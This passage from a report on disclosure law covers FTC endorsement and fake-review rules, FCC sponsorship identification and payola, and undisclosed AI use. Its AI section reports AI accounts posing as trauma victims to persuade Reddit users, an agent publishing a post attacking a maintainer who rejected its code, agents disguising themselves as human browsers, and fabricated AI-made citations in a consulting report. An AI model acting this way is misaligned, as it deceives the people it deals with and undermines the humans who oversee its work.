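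The 2023 revision responded to influencers, purchased reviews and invented endorsers. An endorser can now be anything that appears to be an individual, group or institution, including computer-generated influencers and the made-up customers behind fake reviews. The FTC also added a definition of "clear and conspicuous", a paragraph on the liability of advertising agencies and other intermediaries, and a section on children. Disclosure helps only people who can understand what it implies about the speaker's motives, and the FTC noted that, according to research on cognitive development, disclosures will not work for younger children.

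### Clear, conspicuous and unavoidable

A disclosure is clear and conspicuous if it is hard to miss and ordinary consumers can easily understand it. It has to appear in the same form as the claim, so a spoken endorsement needs a spoken disclosure, and a video that makes its claim both aloud and visually needs a disclosure in both forms. Text must be large enough, have enough contrast and stay on screen long enough for people to read it. Online, including on social media, the disclosure should also be unavoidable. If people can see the praise without clicking, they must be able to see the disclosure without clicking.

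The FTC judges disclosures from the viewpoint of the advertisement's target audience. An English disclosure fails if the advertisement targets people who do not understand English. A disclosure that is easy to read on a computer but not on a phone also fails, because some people will see it on a phone.

Many evasions involve a true disclosure placed where few people will find it. An influencer may mention the sponsor only on a profile page, which people who see a single post can easily miss. Another may put the disclosure so far down a post that readers have to click "more" to see it. The FTC based that example on its case against the company Teami. Even a platform's own disclosure tool may not be enough. In one of the FTC's examples, the tool produces small white text on a light background, next to unrelated words, in a post that disappears after five seconds. A disclosure can also get lost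 when a company reposts an endorsement to its own account.

Other evasions depend on wording. The FTC accepts "#Ad" and does not require endorsers to reveal how much they earned, but the disclosure must convey the kind of connection. A reviewer who discloses getting a 99-cent app for free, but not the $50 that came with it, misleads readers with a true statement. Tags such as "collaboration", or a line thanking the brand, leave readers unsure whether anyone paid. Endorsers must also disclose payment that goes by another name. A student who earns points for posts and exchanges them for concert tickets has a material connection, as does an influencer who gets an unsolicited gift.

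Disclosure does not make every paid endorsement acceptable. If a headphone review site sells higher positions in its rankings, the FTC considers the rankings deceptive even if the site admits to taking the money, because the payments determine the result. A site that ranks products honestly may earn commissions on sales if it discloses them. The FTC treats customer reviews the same way. A company may give people a free product and $30 for an honest review if the review mentions both, but it may not require the review to be positive, even with disclosure. Disclosure helps people judge how much to discount an opinion, but it does not help when the seller has paid for a particular opinion.

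### Advertisers, endorsers and intermediaries

Medical journals relied mainly on authors to reveal a ghostwriter, but the FTC holds advertisers responsible as well as endorsers. Advertisers should tell their endorsers what to disclose, monitor whether they do, and act when they don't. Doing this in good faith reduces the risk of an FTC case but does not eliminate it. Some commenters called the monitoring unreasonable, but the FTC disagreed.

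Endorsers are liable for claims they know or should know to be deceptive, and for hiding their connections to the advertiser. The FTC gives the example of a dermatologist, a paid adviser to a drug company, who posts that the company's acne treatment is "clinically proven". If the dermatologist has seen a study with obvious and serious flaws, both the dermatologist and the company are liable for the claim. If the company showed the dermatologist a sound study but held back a larger one that found no benefit, only the company is liable for the claim. In either case, both may be liable if the dermatologist does not disclose the relationship.

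Advertising agencies, public relations firms and review brokers can be liable too, for example if they hire and direct endorsers who fail to make the necessary disclosures. This liability does not extend to firms that only provide production services. The FTC expects a company to train its employees to reveal where they work when they praise its products, but to monitor their posts only if it asked for them or has other reason to know about them. Without this limit, a large retailer might have to read everything that thousands of employees write online.

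### From guidance to civil penalties

The FTC tells businesses that its guides are not regulations. They explain how it interprets the FTC Act, and ignoring them is not in itself an offense. To win a case, the FTC has to prove that the particular endorsement was deceptive or unfair. A commenter on the draft of the latest revision asked the FTC to make marketers prove that their audience already knew about a connection. The FTC replied in 2023 that it could not shift the burden of proof.

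The Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials, which took effect on October 21, 2024, is binding. The FTC can go straight to federal court over a violation and ask for civil penalties of up to $53,088 each. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) describes six prohibited practices:

- fake reviews, in which the reviewer does not exist, never used the product or misrepresents the experience
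- payment on condition that a review is positive, or that it is negative
- reviews by company insiders who do not disclose their position
- apparently independent review sites that the company controls
- suppression of bad reviews, by intimidation or by passing off a selection as most or all of the reviews
- trade in fake followers, likes and other signs of influence

The ban on fake reviews covers those generated by AI, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). The test is whether the review misrepresents the reviewer's existence or experience, so a real customer who uses AI to describe a real purchase would presumably not break the rule.

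The rule covers much less than the guides. Its disclosure requirement applies only to insiders such as managers and employees, and only under certain conditions. An outside influencer who gives an honest opinion but hides a fee does not violate it. The FTC would have to pursue that influencer under the general ban on deception, using the guides to explain what counts as deception. The new penalties therefore apply mainly to invented reviewers and purchased opinions, and hardly at all to the ordinary hidden payments that the FTC wrote section 255.5 to address.

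The FTC used the rule slowly at first. The legal blog Inside Privacy reported that the agency's first public step came on December 22, 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten companies without naming them. The letters were based on consumer complaints and information from the companies themselves. Arnold & Porter (2026), a law firm, noted that they were not formal findings of a violation. Two cases followed in the spring of 2026.

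### TruHeight and Premium Home Service

TruHeight sold supplements that it advertised as helping children and teenagers grow taller. In April 2026 the FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate scientific evidence for this claim and had supported it with false reviews. Employees had written several thousand five-star reviews on the company's website that appeared to come from customers. The company also offered customers free or discounted products for five-star reviews, and used bots to run fake social media profiles that posted software-generated comments on its pages.

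A real customer who received free supplements had a material connection to TruHeight. Disclosing the gift would not have been enough, because the company gave it in return for a five-star review. The employees had a connection too, and they not only hid it but also posed as customers. The ban on inventing reviewers matters because the bot profiles had no endorser behind them, so a rule that only required endorsers to disclose their connections would not have covered those profiles.

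TruHeight and its two owners settled with the FTC. The FTC first announced a $4 million judgment, part of which it would suspend because they could not pay it all. The final order required them to pay $750,000. The case also involved unsupported health claims, so that sum does not show how much they would have paid for the reviews alone. Each time the company violates the order, it can face a further civil penalty.

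According to the FTC, Premium Home Service created thousands of online listings for local home repair companies that did not exist. When people called, it tried to find independent technicians to do the work. Some callers left one-star reviews, and the company allegedly posted five-star reviews from invented customers to dilute them.

Dilution works because many shoppers look only at the average. Suppose four customers give a listing one star each. If the owner adds 16 fake five-star reviews, the average rises from 1.0 to 4.2. The four honest reviews are still there, but a shopper who compares only averages will never read them.

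On May 11, 2026, the Department of Justice and the state of Illinois sued the company in federal court after the FTC referred the case. They asked for civil penalties, compensation for consumers and a permanent ban on such conduct. The case tests the rule more strongly than TruHeight's settlement did because the government is asking a judge to impose the penalties.

The largest payment over misleading reviews came in November 2026, when the fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million. *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that the FTC had accused the company of misleading customers about its reviews, as well as about shipping times and the origin of its cotton. The money will compensate customers and is not a civil penalty. Shein admitted no liability but must stop suppressing negative reviews.

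The FTC has been more lenient toward a company that supplied a writing tool. In 2024 it banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering to generate reviews, because subscribers could use it to produce false ones. Mondaq reports that the FTC later set the ban aside in response to President Trump's executive order on AI. The FTC concluded that its complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the ban placed an undue burden on AI innovation. Businesses that post fake reviews are still liable, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

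### How many influencers disclose

Researchers and regulators have reviewed large numbers of posts to measure how often ordinary endorsers comply, which enforcement cases do not show. Most of these reviews found that disclosure was uncommon.

In 2018 Arunesh Mathur, Arvind Narayanan and Marshini Chetty searched YouTube and Pinterest for affiliate links, which earn the person who posts them a commission on sales. Such links have recognizable web addresses, so the researchers could identify a financial connection without asking anyone. Only about 10% of the content with these links had any disclosure. The FTC regards these commissions as a material connection that needs disclosure.

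In 2024 the European Commission and national consumer authorities published the results of a sweep of 576 influencers. Nearly all of them posted commercial content, but only one in five systematically disclosed that it was commercial.

Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the industry's self-regulator, has found higher rates. In a 2021 report on Instagram Stories by 122 influencers, it judged that 35% of the advertisements were clearly labeled. The figure for 2024 was 57%.

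These percentages can't be used to rank countries or platforms, because they measure different things. The American researchers counted pieces of content and accepted any disclosure, however poor. The ASA counted advertisements and checked whether each was adequately labeled. The European authorities counted people and checked whether they disclosed consistently, which is a much harder standard to meet. If ten influencers each adequately label nine of their ten advertisements, the British method could give a compliance rate of 90% and the European method a rate of zero, because none of the influencers discloses every time.

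Like attempts to count ghost authors, all these studies tend to miss well-hidden cases. An observer can recognize an affiliate link, a discount code or a post that reads like an advertisement, but will probably miss a natural-sounding recommendation that a company quietly paid for. If the sample leaves out such posts, the true rate of disclosure is lower than the measured rate by an unknown amount.

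### Whether monitoring explains the British rise

The British figures are the only ones here that show a change over time, and they cover a period when the ASA was also enforcing its rules. After the 2021 report, it warned influencers that it would keep checking and began naming repeat offenders on its website. Influencers who depend on brand contracts have good reason to fear being named, so monitoring may well have raised compliance.

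The figures cannot prove it, however. There was no comparable group of influencers whom the ASA left alone, and over the same period platforms made their labeling tools easier to use and brands and agencies gained experience of the rules. The ASA also examined a different set of accounts in 2024 and included TikTok as well as Instagram, so part of the rise could come from the change in sample. A better test would be to choose influencers at random, warn half of them, and compare how both halves label their advertisements over the following months.

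## Sponsorship identification in broadcasting

American law requires a radio or television station that takes money for something it airs to tell the audience that someone paid and who it was, so a label such as "#Ad" is not enough. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the stations, enforces the rule. Because a station may not know about a payment, or may know only a go-between, much of the law deals with how the information should reach the station.

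### From the Radio Act to section 317

Judge Bork recounts in *Loveday v. FCC* (1983) that the rule began in 1924, when Representative Ewin Davis suggested in Congress that broadcasters identify paid advertisements, as a postal law already required newspapers and magazines to do. A House committee later said the purpose was "to make sure that advertising shall not be hidden from the listener". The requirement became section 19 of the Radio Act of 1927. Congress carried it over without debate into the Communications Act of 1934 as section 317, and legal commentators hardly noticed it.

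The US Code's *Announcement of payment for broadcast* (2019) requires a station that receives "money, service or other valuable consideration" for what it airs to identify the sponsor at the time of the broadcast. Ordinary commercials seldom need a separate announcement. Judge Henderson (2025) notes in *National Association of Broadcasters v. Federal Communications Commission* that the FCC accepts a company or product name when it makes the sponsor clear.

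According to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *NAB v. FCC*, an increase in unattributed political messages during the 1944 presidential campaign apparently led the FCC to adopt a stricter rule that year. Stations had to identify the source of political or controversial programs, even those they received for free. When an advertising agency was acting for a client, the station had to name the client instead of the agency, but only if it knew about the arrangement.

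### The disc jockeys' money

In the late 1950s, investigators found that record companies had secretly paid disc jockeys and that game show contestants had received the answers in advance. A congressional subcommittee held 19 days of hearings on payola and related practices, with 57 witnesses. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, 335 disc jockeys admitted to receiving a total of more than $263,000, an average of about $785 each.

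Section 317 covered payments to the station. But station owners had delegated the choice of records to disc jockeys and other staff, who took the money themselves. An owner who had received nothing could argue that the station had nothing to announce. In March 1960 the FCC proposed to treat a payment to the employee who chose the programs like a payment to the station. The radio and television industries strongly opposed this reading of the law, and Congress settled the matter by amending the Communications Act that September.

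### Reporting up the chain

Suppose a record company gives a promoter $2,000 to pass on to a radio station's music director, who then plays one of the company's songs. Congress designed the 1960 amendments to bring such a payment to listeners' attention in four steps:

1. The record company and the promoter must report the payment before the song airs.
2. The music director must report having accepted it.
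3. The station must use "reasonable diligence" to obtain this information from its employees and from others it deals with directly, so it cannot simply wait for reports.
4. Once the station has a report, it must make the announcement as if it had received the money itself.

The reporting duties are in section 508 of Title 47 of the US Code. The matching section of the Communications Act was also section 508 until Congress renumbered it as 507 in 1980, and lawyers use both numbers.

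Longer chains work the same way. If a car maker pays an independent producer to feature a car in a program, the producer must tell the next company in line, and so on until the information reaches the station. *Identifying TV Political and Issue Ad Sponsors in the Digital Age* (Scherer, 2020) describes the duty as covering the entire chain of production and distribution. The party that pays must also report the relationship. A comparable rule in medicine would have required Wyeth itself to tell the journals that it was paying DesignWrite.

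Hiding the payment is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The Department of Justice handles criminal cases, while the FCC can act against the station. The FCC explains that a record company may legally pay a station to play its records if the station announces the sponsorship when they air.

Congress also had to decide which gifts count as payment, and a House report gave 27 examples. If a furniture shop lends a talk show a sofa, the station need not announce the loan when the sofa merely appears on the set, but it must when the host praises the shop in return, because the praise goes beyond what using the sofa reasonably requires.

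### Promoters, free news segments and free concerts

People who agree to a secret payment have a reason not to report it, and they can disguise it as something else. For example, a record company can hire an independent promoter to deal with stations. The reporting duty covers the company's agents too, but the station may know only about the promoter. If the promoter calls the money a fee for advice, a station owner who asks about payments for airplay may hear that there were none.

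A video news release is a finished segment that a company or government agency sends to stations, which can air it as if their own reporters had made it. The station receives no money but saves the cost of filming. Under section 317, material supplied for free generally doesn't count as payment unless the supplier gets an unusually prominent mention in return. The FCC may still require an announcement if the material is political or controversial. A medical device manufacturer's segment on back pain is neither, so if it showed the device only briefly, it might need no announcement, and viewers would not know that the manufacturer had filmed it.

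In what the FCC (2026) calls "showola", a station presses artists to play at its concerts for little or no money in exchange for more favorable airtime. The station has to announce such a trade because a free performance is a service. But artists may also play for free because they want the exposure, which is legal. The trade can be unspoken, since singers can guess what might happen if they turn down a company that owns many of the stations that play their records.

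### Sinclair's cancer segments

In April 2016 the FCC received an anonymous complaint about Sinclair Broadcast Group, which owned nearly 200 television stations. TV Technology's *FCC Slaps Sinclair With $13M Fine for Sponsorship ID Violation* reports that Sinclair had allegedly aired segments about the Huntsman Cancer Institute during news programs without disclosing that the Huntsman Cancer Foundation had paid for them. Some looked like independent reporting. According to BloombergQuint's *FCC Proposes Fining Sinclair for Not Saying Programs Are Ads*, the segments ran on 64 Sinclair stations and 13 others. Those 13 stations depended on someone earlier in the distribution chain to tell them about the sponsor.

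The FCC's *Sinclair Broadcast Group, Inc* (2017) proposed a fine of $13,376,200. The law firm Davis+Gilbert explains that the FCC multiplied a base fine of $4,000 by 1,723 apparent violations to get $6,892,000, then nearly doubled it. Next TV's *FCC Proposes $13M Sinclair Fine Over Paid Programming* reports that the FCC cited the gravity of the case and Sinclair's history of breaking other FCC rules. Two commissioners wanted more than $82 million, or roughly $47,600 per violation instead of $7,763. Sinclair (2017) blamed "simple human error" and called the proposed fine unreasonable.

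The proposed fine was more than three times the next largest under the sponsorship rules. Ten years earlier, the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2007) had proposed fining Sonshine Family Television $40,000 because its Pennsylvania station did not identify the sponsors of paid programs.

In May 2020 Sinclair agreed to pay $48 million. The settlement, which Scherer cites, ended all the FCC's pending investigations of the company, so the payment covered more than the cancer segments.

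Congress wrote the 1960 amendments for station owners who didn't know what payments their disc jockeys were taking. At Sinclair, the station owner itself provided the sponsored segments. More reporting by employees to the owner would not necessarily have helped, because the information also had to get from the company to its newsrooms, to the other stations and finally to viewers.

### The iHeartMedia consent decree

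Brendan Carr supported the Sinclair fine, writing in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr* (2017) that the rules help the public distinguish paid programming from independent content. By 2025 Carr was the FCC's chairman, and the agency was investigating iHeartMedia, the largest owner of radio stations in the United States.

In January 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn told the FCC that stations and networks were offering more airtime to artists who performed for free, and implying that those who declined might get less. iHeart denied trading airplay for performances. Its chief executive, Robert Pittman, compared the short sets at its festivals to movie trailers and said artists wanted to play them because they led to more ticket sales and streams.

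The investigation ended on July 9, 2026, with a consent decree, a settlement that has the force of an FCC order. The decree, *iHeartMedia, Inc* (2026), imposes no fine. iHeart accepted its account of the facts as accurate but admitted no violation. That account describes the allegations, the FCC's questions and the company's denials, but does not find that any station traded airplay for a performance. The lack of such a finding may partly explain why the outcome was much milder than the fine proposed for Sinclair, in a case where the FCC had counted specific broadcasts.

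iHeart had 30 days to appoint a senior manager as compliance officer and 90 days to train the staff who deal with artists or music programming. It must repeat the training every year, run a hotline for employees and protect whistleblowers. The decree states that reasonable diligence takes more than having employees sign statements that they will not break the payola rules. When iHeart invites artists to perform, it must tell them that performing will not affect their airplay. Those who perform must also learn how to report suspected payola directly to the FCC.

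The public notices cover iHeart's biggest events and its concerts in ten radio markets, including Nashville. A website must list each event's date, place and artists, and state that an artist or record label may have contributed to the costs and that an artist may get a "natural increase in airplay" around the event. Music stations must periodically announce where listeners can find these notices. If iHeart plays an artist more because of an agreement, it must still make the usual sponsorship announcement. A listener who hears only the general notice cannot tell whether a particular song is on the air because of a concert.

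The more useful information goes to the FCC. Three of iHeart's four compliance reports must list every artist invited to the events covered by the website and state whether the artist agreed to perform and how much iHeart paid. They must also give the artist's airplay for the three months before and after the performance. If plays rise from 200 to 400, the cause could be a secret bargain or a successful new single, so the FCC can use the figures to decide where to look but not to prove a violation. A comparison with artists who declined would help, but the decree does not clearly require airplay figures for them. Blackburn's complaint was partly about what happened to those artists. The FCC can ask for more information. Most of the obligations expire after three years.

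### Asking the sponsor and checking the answer

Courts have repeatedly had to decide what a station should do when it suspects that the named sponsor is a front. Bork describes a case from the early 1960s in which an advertising agency bought time on the Kentucky station WHAS for a program attacking Albert Chandler, a candidate for governor. The station had reason to know that the campaign of Chandler's opponent was funding the program, but it named a "Committee for Good Government" as the sponsor. The FCC fined the station but lost in court because another part of its rules allowed stations to name whoever had paid them. The FCC changed the rules in 1975. The text quoted by the FCC (1996) requires a station to name the principal if it knows, or could learn through reasonable diligence, that it is dealing with an agent.

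*Loveday* tested the new wording. In 1980 Californians voted on Proposition 10, which would have required separate smoking and non-smoking areas in most enclosed public places and workplaces. A committee called Californians Against Regulatory Excess bought advertisements against it. Supporters of the proposition wrote to the stations asking them to name the tobacco industry as the sponsor, claiming that tobacco companies had supplied 98% of the $389,099 the committee had reported receiving. The committee replied that tobacco companies had contributed but that it was not their agent. Apparently no station changed its announcement, and voters rejected the proposition.

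The committee later admitted to the FCC that virtually all its money came from tobacco companies. The FCC still found that the stations had acted reasonably, since there was no evidence that the companies controlled the content of the advertisements. The appeals court agreed. Bork reasoned that stations have no power to subpoena documents or summon witnesses, and that some have only one person on the premises. If they had to investigate every accusation, many would refuse political advertisements, and campaigners could silence opponents by making baseless charges.

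These are good reasons not to make a small station investigate its customers. But the committee name that Californians heard revealed almost nothing about who had paid. Bork left open whether a station might have to insist on another name if the evidence were stronger.

### Foreign governments as sponsors

A foreign government has even more reason to use a front. According to Henderson, an arm of the Chinese government used a subsidiary to lease almost all the airtime on a station in the Washington, D.C., area, and the FCC received information that Russia was paying middlemen to get its state media on the air. In 2021 the FCC required stations that lease airtime to ask each customer whether it, or anyone else involved in producing or distributing the program, was acting for a foreign government. Stations also had to look up each customer's name in two federal sources, including a Department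 of Justice website on foreign agents.

The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) successfully challenged the lookup requirement. Judge Walker (2022), in *National Association of Broadcasters v. FCC*, held that section 317 imposes "a duty of inquiry, not a duty of investigation". The law requires stations to seek information from employees and from people they deal with directly, not from government websites.

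A piece in the Yale Journal on Regulation criticizes the ruling by comparing foreign sponsorship with payola. Congress told stations to ask their employees because disc jockeys know whether they have been paid. Asking a foreign government's front organization is much less useful because the front exists to hide the answer. The criticism is convincing about what would work, but the court's reading follows the statute's text closely, and Congress would be the safest place to seek a change.

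In 2024 the FCC gave stations two options. A station can certify that it has asked the required questions and request a similar certificate from the customer, or it can ask the customer to search the two federal sources for the customer's own name and send a screenshot. The second option gets around the 2022 ruling because the customer does the search that the FCC could not require of the station. The station has met its duty even if the customer lies or doesn't reply. In August 2025 the appeals court upheld this version of the rule. Henderson wrote that stations "must ask the right questions, not require the right answers". A false certificate would at least give investigators a record of who made the claim.

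The FCC postponed compliance twice. The 2024 procedures have applied to new and renewed leases of airtime since June 7, 2026 (FCC, 2026). They were also supposed to cover paid public service announcements and advertisements on political issues, but the FCC suspended that part for up to two years while it considers the costs. The FCC noted that it had no evidence of foreign governments sponsoring such advertisements, but this is weak reassurance because a successfully hidden sponsor would leave none.

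In late 2026, a station therefore has to get a certificate or screenshot from a customer who leases an hour, but not from one who buys a 30-second advertisement about a political issue. It must still make ordinary inquiries about who is sponsoring the advertisement. If the station actually knows that a foreign government is behind the advertisement, it must say so on air. *FCC Further Delays (2026)*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that the announcement must identify both the country and the government body that paid.

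### What reporting up the chain achieved

The 1960 amendments closed the gap that the disc jockeys had exposed. A station owner is no longer excused from making an announcement just because the money went to an employee, and an employee who takes money secretly risks prison. The FCC also has less to prove than the FTC does in endorsement cases. It must show that someone paid and that the station made no announcement, but not what the audience expected.

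It is harder to tell whether payola became less common. When people report a payment and the station announces it, no enforcement case follows, so the cases are almost all failures to disclose. The Sinclair investigation started with an anonymous complaint and the iHeart investigation with a senator's letter, not with the reports that payers and recipients are supposed to make. The reporting chain probably works best for people who are willing to comply and need to know whom to tell. It depends on someone breaking the agreement when people agree to keep a payment secret.

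The chain also has to end at a company the FCC regulates. Similar rules apply to satellite services and to programs that cable operators control, but Scherer found in 2020 that they did not cover video services delivered over the internet. The same political advertisement could therefore name its sponsor when broadcast but omit the name when streamed to the same television set. Broadcasters have complained about such differences, and NAB (2022) argued that audiences should know when they are seeing foreign propaganda, whatever the medium.

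Even on regulated channels, software has begun to replace some of the people who handle advertising. Scherer describes automated systems that plan, sell and deliver television advertisements without any contact between the buyer's staff and the seller's. The 1960 amendments rely on an employee who deals with the advertiser and can be questioned and, if necessary, prosecuted. There would also be no such employee if AI agents made the deal.

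## How AI delegation is hidden and how often

The payola rules assume that someone at the station knows about the payment and could tell the owner. In undisclosed AI delegation, the person who knows is usually the principal. The principal can sign work that an AI system did, let an agent pass as a person, or stay anonymous while running an agent that is openly software. Each kind of concealment has a well-documented case, but their frequency is much harder to establish. The best figures come from scientific publishing, where many journals already require authors to disclose AI use.

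### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which enforces the obligations of people on unemployment benefits. DEWR agreed that Deloitte could analyze the system's code with a tool based on ChatGPT. Before delivering the report, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and the firm's own AI tool, MyAssist, for two tasks outside that agreement, shortening a summary of a court case and completing and formatting the citations. Deloitte described both tasks in a letter of September 2, 2025 to the Department of Finance, which later released it.

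The report, dated July 4, 2025, cited two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that they do not exist. It also cited an apparently nonexistent article by Carolyn Adams and gave the wrong title for one by Terry Carney. A journalist asked DEWR about these errors on August 22. Deloitte said in its letter that its staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but missed others.

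Deloitte wrote that it had told DEWR the nature and cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at DEWR, replied that the firm had apologized for "poorly transcribed citations" but had never attributed the errors to generative AI. In her letter, which DEWR released, she also noted Deloitte's admission that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI use, and she asked the firm to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11.

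Deloitte delivered a corrected report in September and stood by its findings. Its cover letter listed a new passage about the agreed use of AI for code analysis, but none about the AI use that had probably caused the errors. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) needed further corrections in February 2026.

The undisclosed work was a small part of the review, and it involved AI tools doing narrow tasks rather than an agent working by itself. DEWR, the client, complained in writing and Deloitte admitted breaking its own policy, which is strong evidence that DEWR didn't know about the work. The evidence that anyone hid it on purpose is weaker. Staff who used a tool to format footnotes may not have thought to report it.

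### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Researchers from the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to post 1,783 comments there over about four months, according to The Decoder. The accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025.

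Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes a note in which the researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. They argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible. The moderators reported that the university had formally warned the lead researcher but would not block publication, because it considered the risks minimal. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that Reddit was making formal legal demands against the researchers.

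The researchers wrote that they manually reviewed every comment to make sure it was not harmful. An account still falsely claimed to be a Black man, so a rule excusing AI text that a person had approved might have excused these comments too.

Users awarded the accounts 137 "deltas", about one for every 13 comments. A delta is the forum's symbol for an argument that changed or seriously challenged a user's view. AI comments therefore persuaded some people who hadn't been told they were dealing with software. But the deltas don't show whether the concealment made the comments more persuasive, because the researchers had no accounts openly labeled as AI for comparison.

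### An agent with an anonymous operator

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the proposal because the project requires human involvement in new code. The agent responded with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). The post was about 1,100 words long and attacked him by name.

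The agent openly ran on OpenClaw, a system for autonomous agents, but nobody outside knew who had set it up. Some days later the operator came forward, still anonymously. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh quotes the operator's claim to have supervised the agent with "five to ten word replies". The operator called the project a social experiment and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator had also switched between AI models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

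Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had written and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person had pretended to be an agent. The code proposal, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, which is some evidence for autonomy. But these odds are the victim's personal estimate, and no one can verify the operator's account. If the operator were known, investigators could ask for the agent's complete logs, which would probably settle the question.

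### What agents reveal by default

MJ Rathbun was at least recognizable as software. In the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of 30 widely used agents disclose by default to users or third parties that they are AI. They relied on public documents and correspondence with developers up to December 31, 2025, and did not test the agents' behavior. Some of the 21 may therefore identify themselves anyway, and some of the other nine may not always do so. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments on the entries.

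Websites can sometimes recognize an agent that does not announce itself. A program that requests a web page sends a user-agent string, a short text that normally names the program. The developers of seven of the 30 agents publish stable strings and their agents' internet addresses, so a website can check both. Six other agents send strings like those of the Chrome browser and connect from home or local addresses, which makes them look like human visitors. The company Browser Use advertises that its agent can get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". Staufer warned in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that website operators can no longer tell people, legitimate agents and content-scraping bots apart.

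Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically. A website can check the signature against a published key to confirm that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but the signature doesn't identify the user the agent was acting for.

Some companies argue that agents should not have to follow the rules websites set for bots. Perplexity says its AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch content for a user. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent.

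### What medical journals require

Medical journals have had rules on AI disclosure for several years, and the rules are becoming more detailed. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* makes people responsible for checking any content produced with AI. In August 2026 the JAMA Network, a group of leading medical journals, issued guidance that distinguishes between tasks. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) summarizes it:

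- Authors may use AI to check grammar and spelling without disclosing it.
- They must disclose AI use in preparing a manuscript, searching the literature, translating, conducting research or making charts.
- They may not use AI to generate or format references, to draft opinion pieces, letters or online comments, or to create or alter clinical images, except as part of a disclosed research method.

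Authors who use AI to help with a manuscript must name the software, its version and its manufacturer, give the dates of use, describe what it did, and confirm that they take responsibility for the result. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) quotes the journals' principle that authors "must be responsible for the accuracy of all content". The ban on AI-formatted references covers the task that went wrong at Deloitte.

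RheumNow's summary includes its own disclosure that its author used AI to research and organize the article and takes responsibility for its accuracy. That is more than many readers get, but it would fall short of JAMA's standard because it does not name the software.

In 2025, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, made undisclosed AI use a possible reason for retraction. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE recommends retracting papers for "any form of misrepresentation", and its examples include fraud, fictitious authorship and "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence". This wording sets no minimum amount of AI use, so an editor could put undisclosed AI translation in the same category as an invented author.

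Editors have rarely acted on suspected undeclared AI text. Glynn (2024) analyzed 768 published examples and found that journals had corrected very few, and that the corrections were often inadequate. Most of the examples were published before COPE changed its guidelines, so they show how journals enforced their own policies rather than how they have responded to COPE. Like the counts of ghost authors, Glynn's collection probably misses the well-hidden cases.

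### How many authors disclose AI use

At many journals, few authors disclose AI use. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) examined 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in 2024, after the publisher made disclosure mandatory. Authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of the manuscripts, whereas earlier studies suggested that 28% to 76% of researchers used AI.

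Concealment probably explains some of the gap, but surveys and disclosure forms measure different things. A survey question may cover any use of AI, while a disclosure form covers one manuscript. A researcher who uses AI for one of five submitted manuscripts could truthfully answer yes to the survey and disclose AI use in only 20% of them.

Disclosure rates also depend on whether and how anyone asks. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) searched 1.8 million engineering articles for disclosures and found them in 1.1% of the articles from 2024 and 3.7% of those from 2025. These are lower bounds because the search recognized only three types of statement. The disclosures were concentrated at Elsevier, probably because it asks authors for a separate declaration on AI. The increase may therefore partly reflect more requests for disclosure rather than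 more AI use or more honesty.

Disclosure is far more common at two major computer science conferences. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found disclosures in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and in 40% of the papers examined from EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Neither conference strictly enforced its policy. ICLR authors write a statement in their own words, while EMNLP authors fill in a checklist. Most of the disclosures were about using AI to edit the paper, which researchers see less need to disclose.

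Even when many authors disclose AI use, their disclosures may be uninformative. An identical statement appeared in 95 ICLR submissions. It might be true of some of them, but 95 unrelated papers are unlikely to have involved AI in exactly the same way. Burch and Dambha-Miller (2026), in *Artificial intelligence ethics*, argue that authors should report which AI system they used, for what purpose and with what prompts, rather than only that they used AI. Their editorial opens with a paragraph written by ChatGPT, and they disclose this in the next paragraph, along with the prompt. Readers can therefore see exactly which words came from the software, which they cannot learn from the 95 identical statements.

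### Estimating what authors leave out

Researchers can estimate undisclosed use by running papers through software that looks for AI-generated text. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* for 7,251 articles published in *JAMA Network Open* between January 2022 and March 2025. They used a commercial detector, Originality.AI, and flagged an article if the detector gave a probability above 50% that more than a tenth of the text came from AI.

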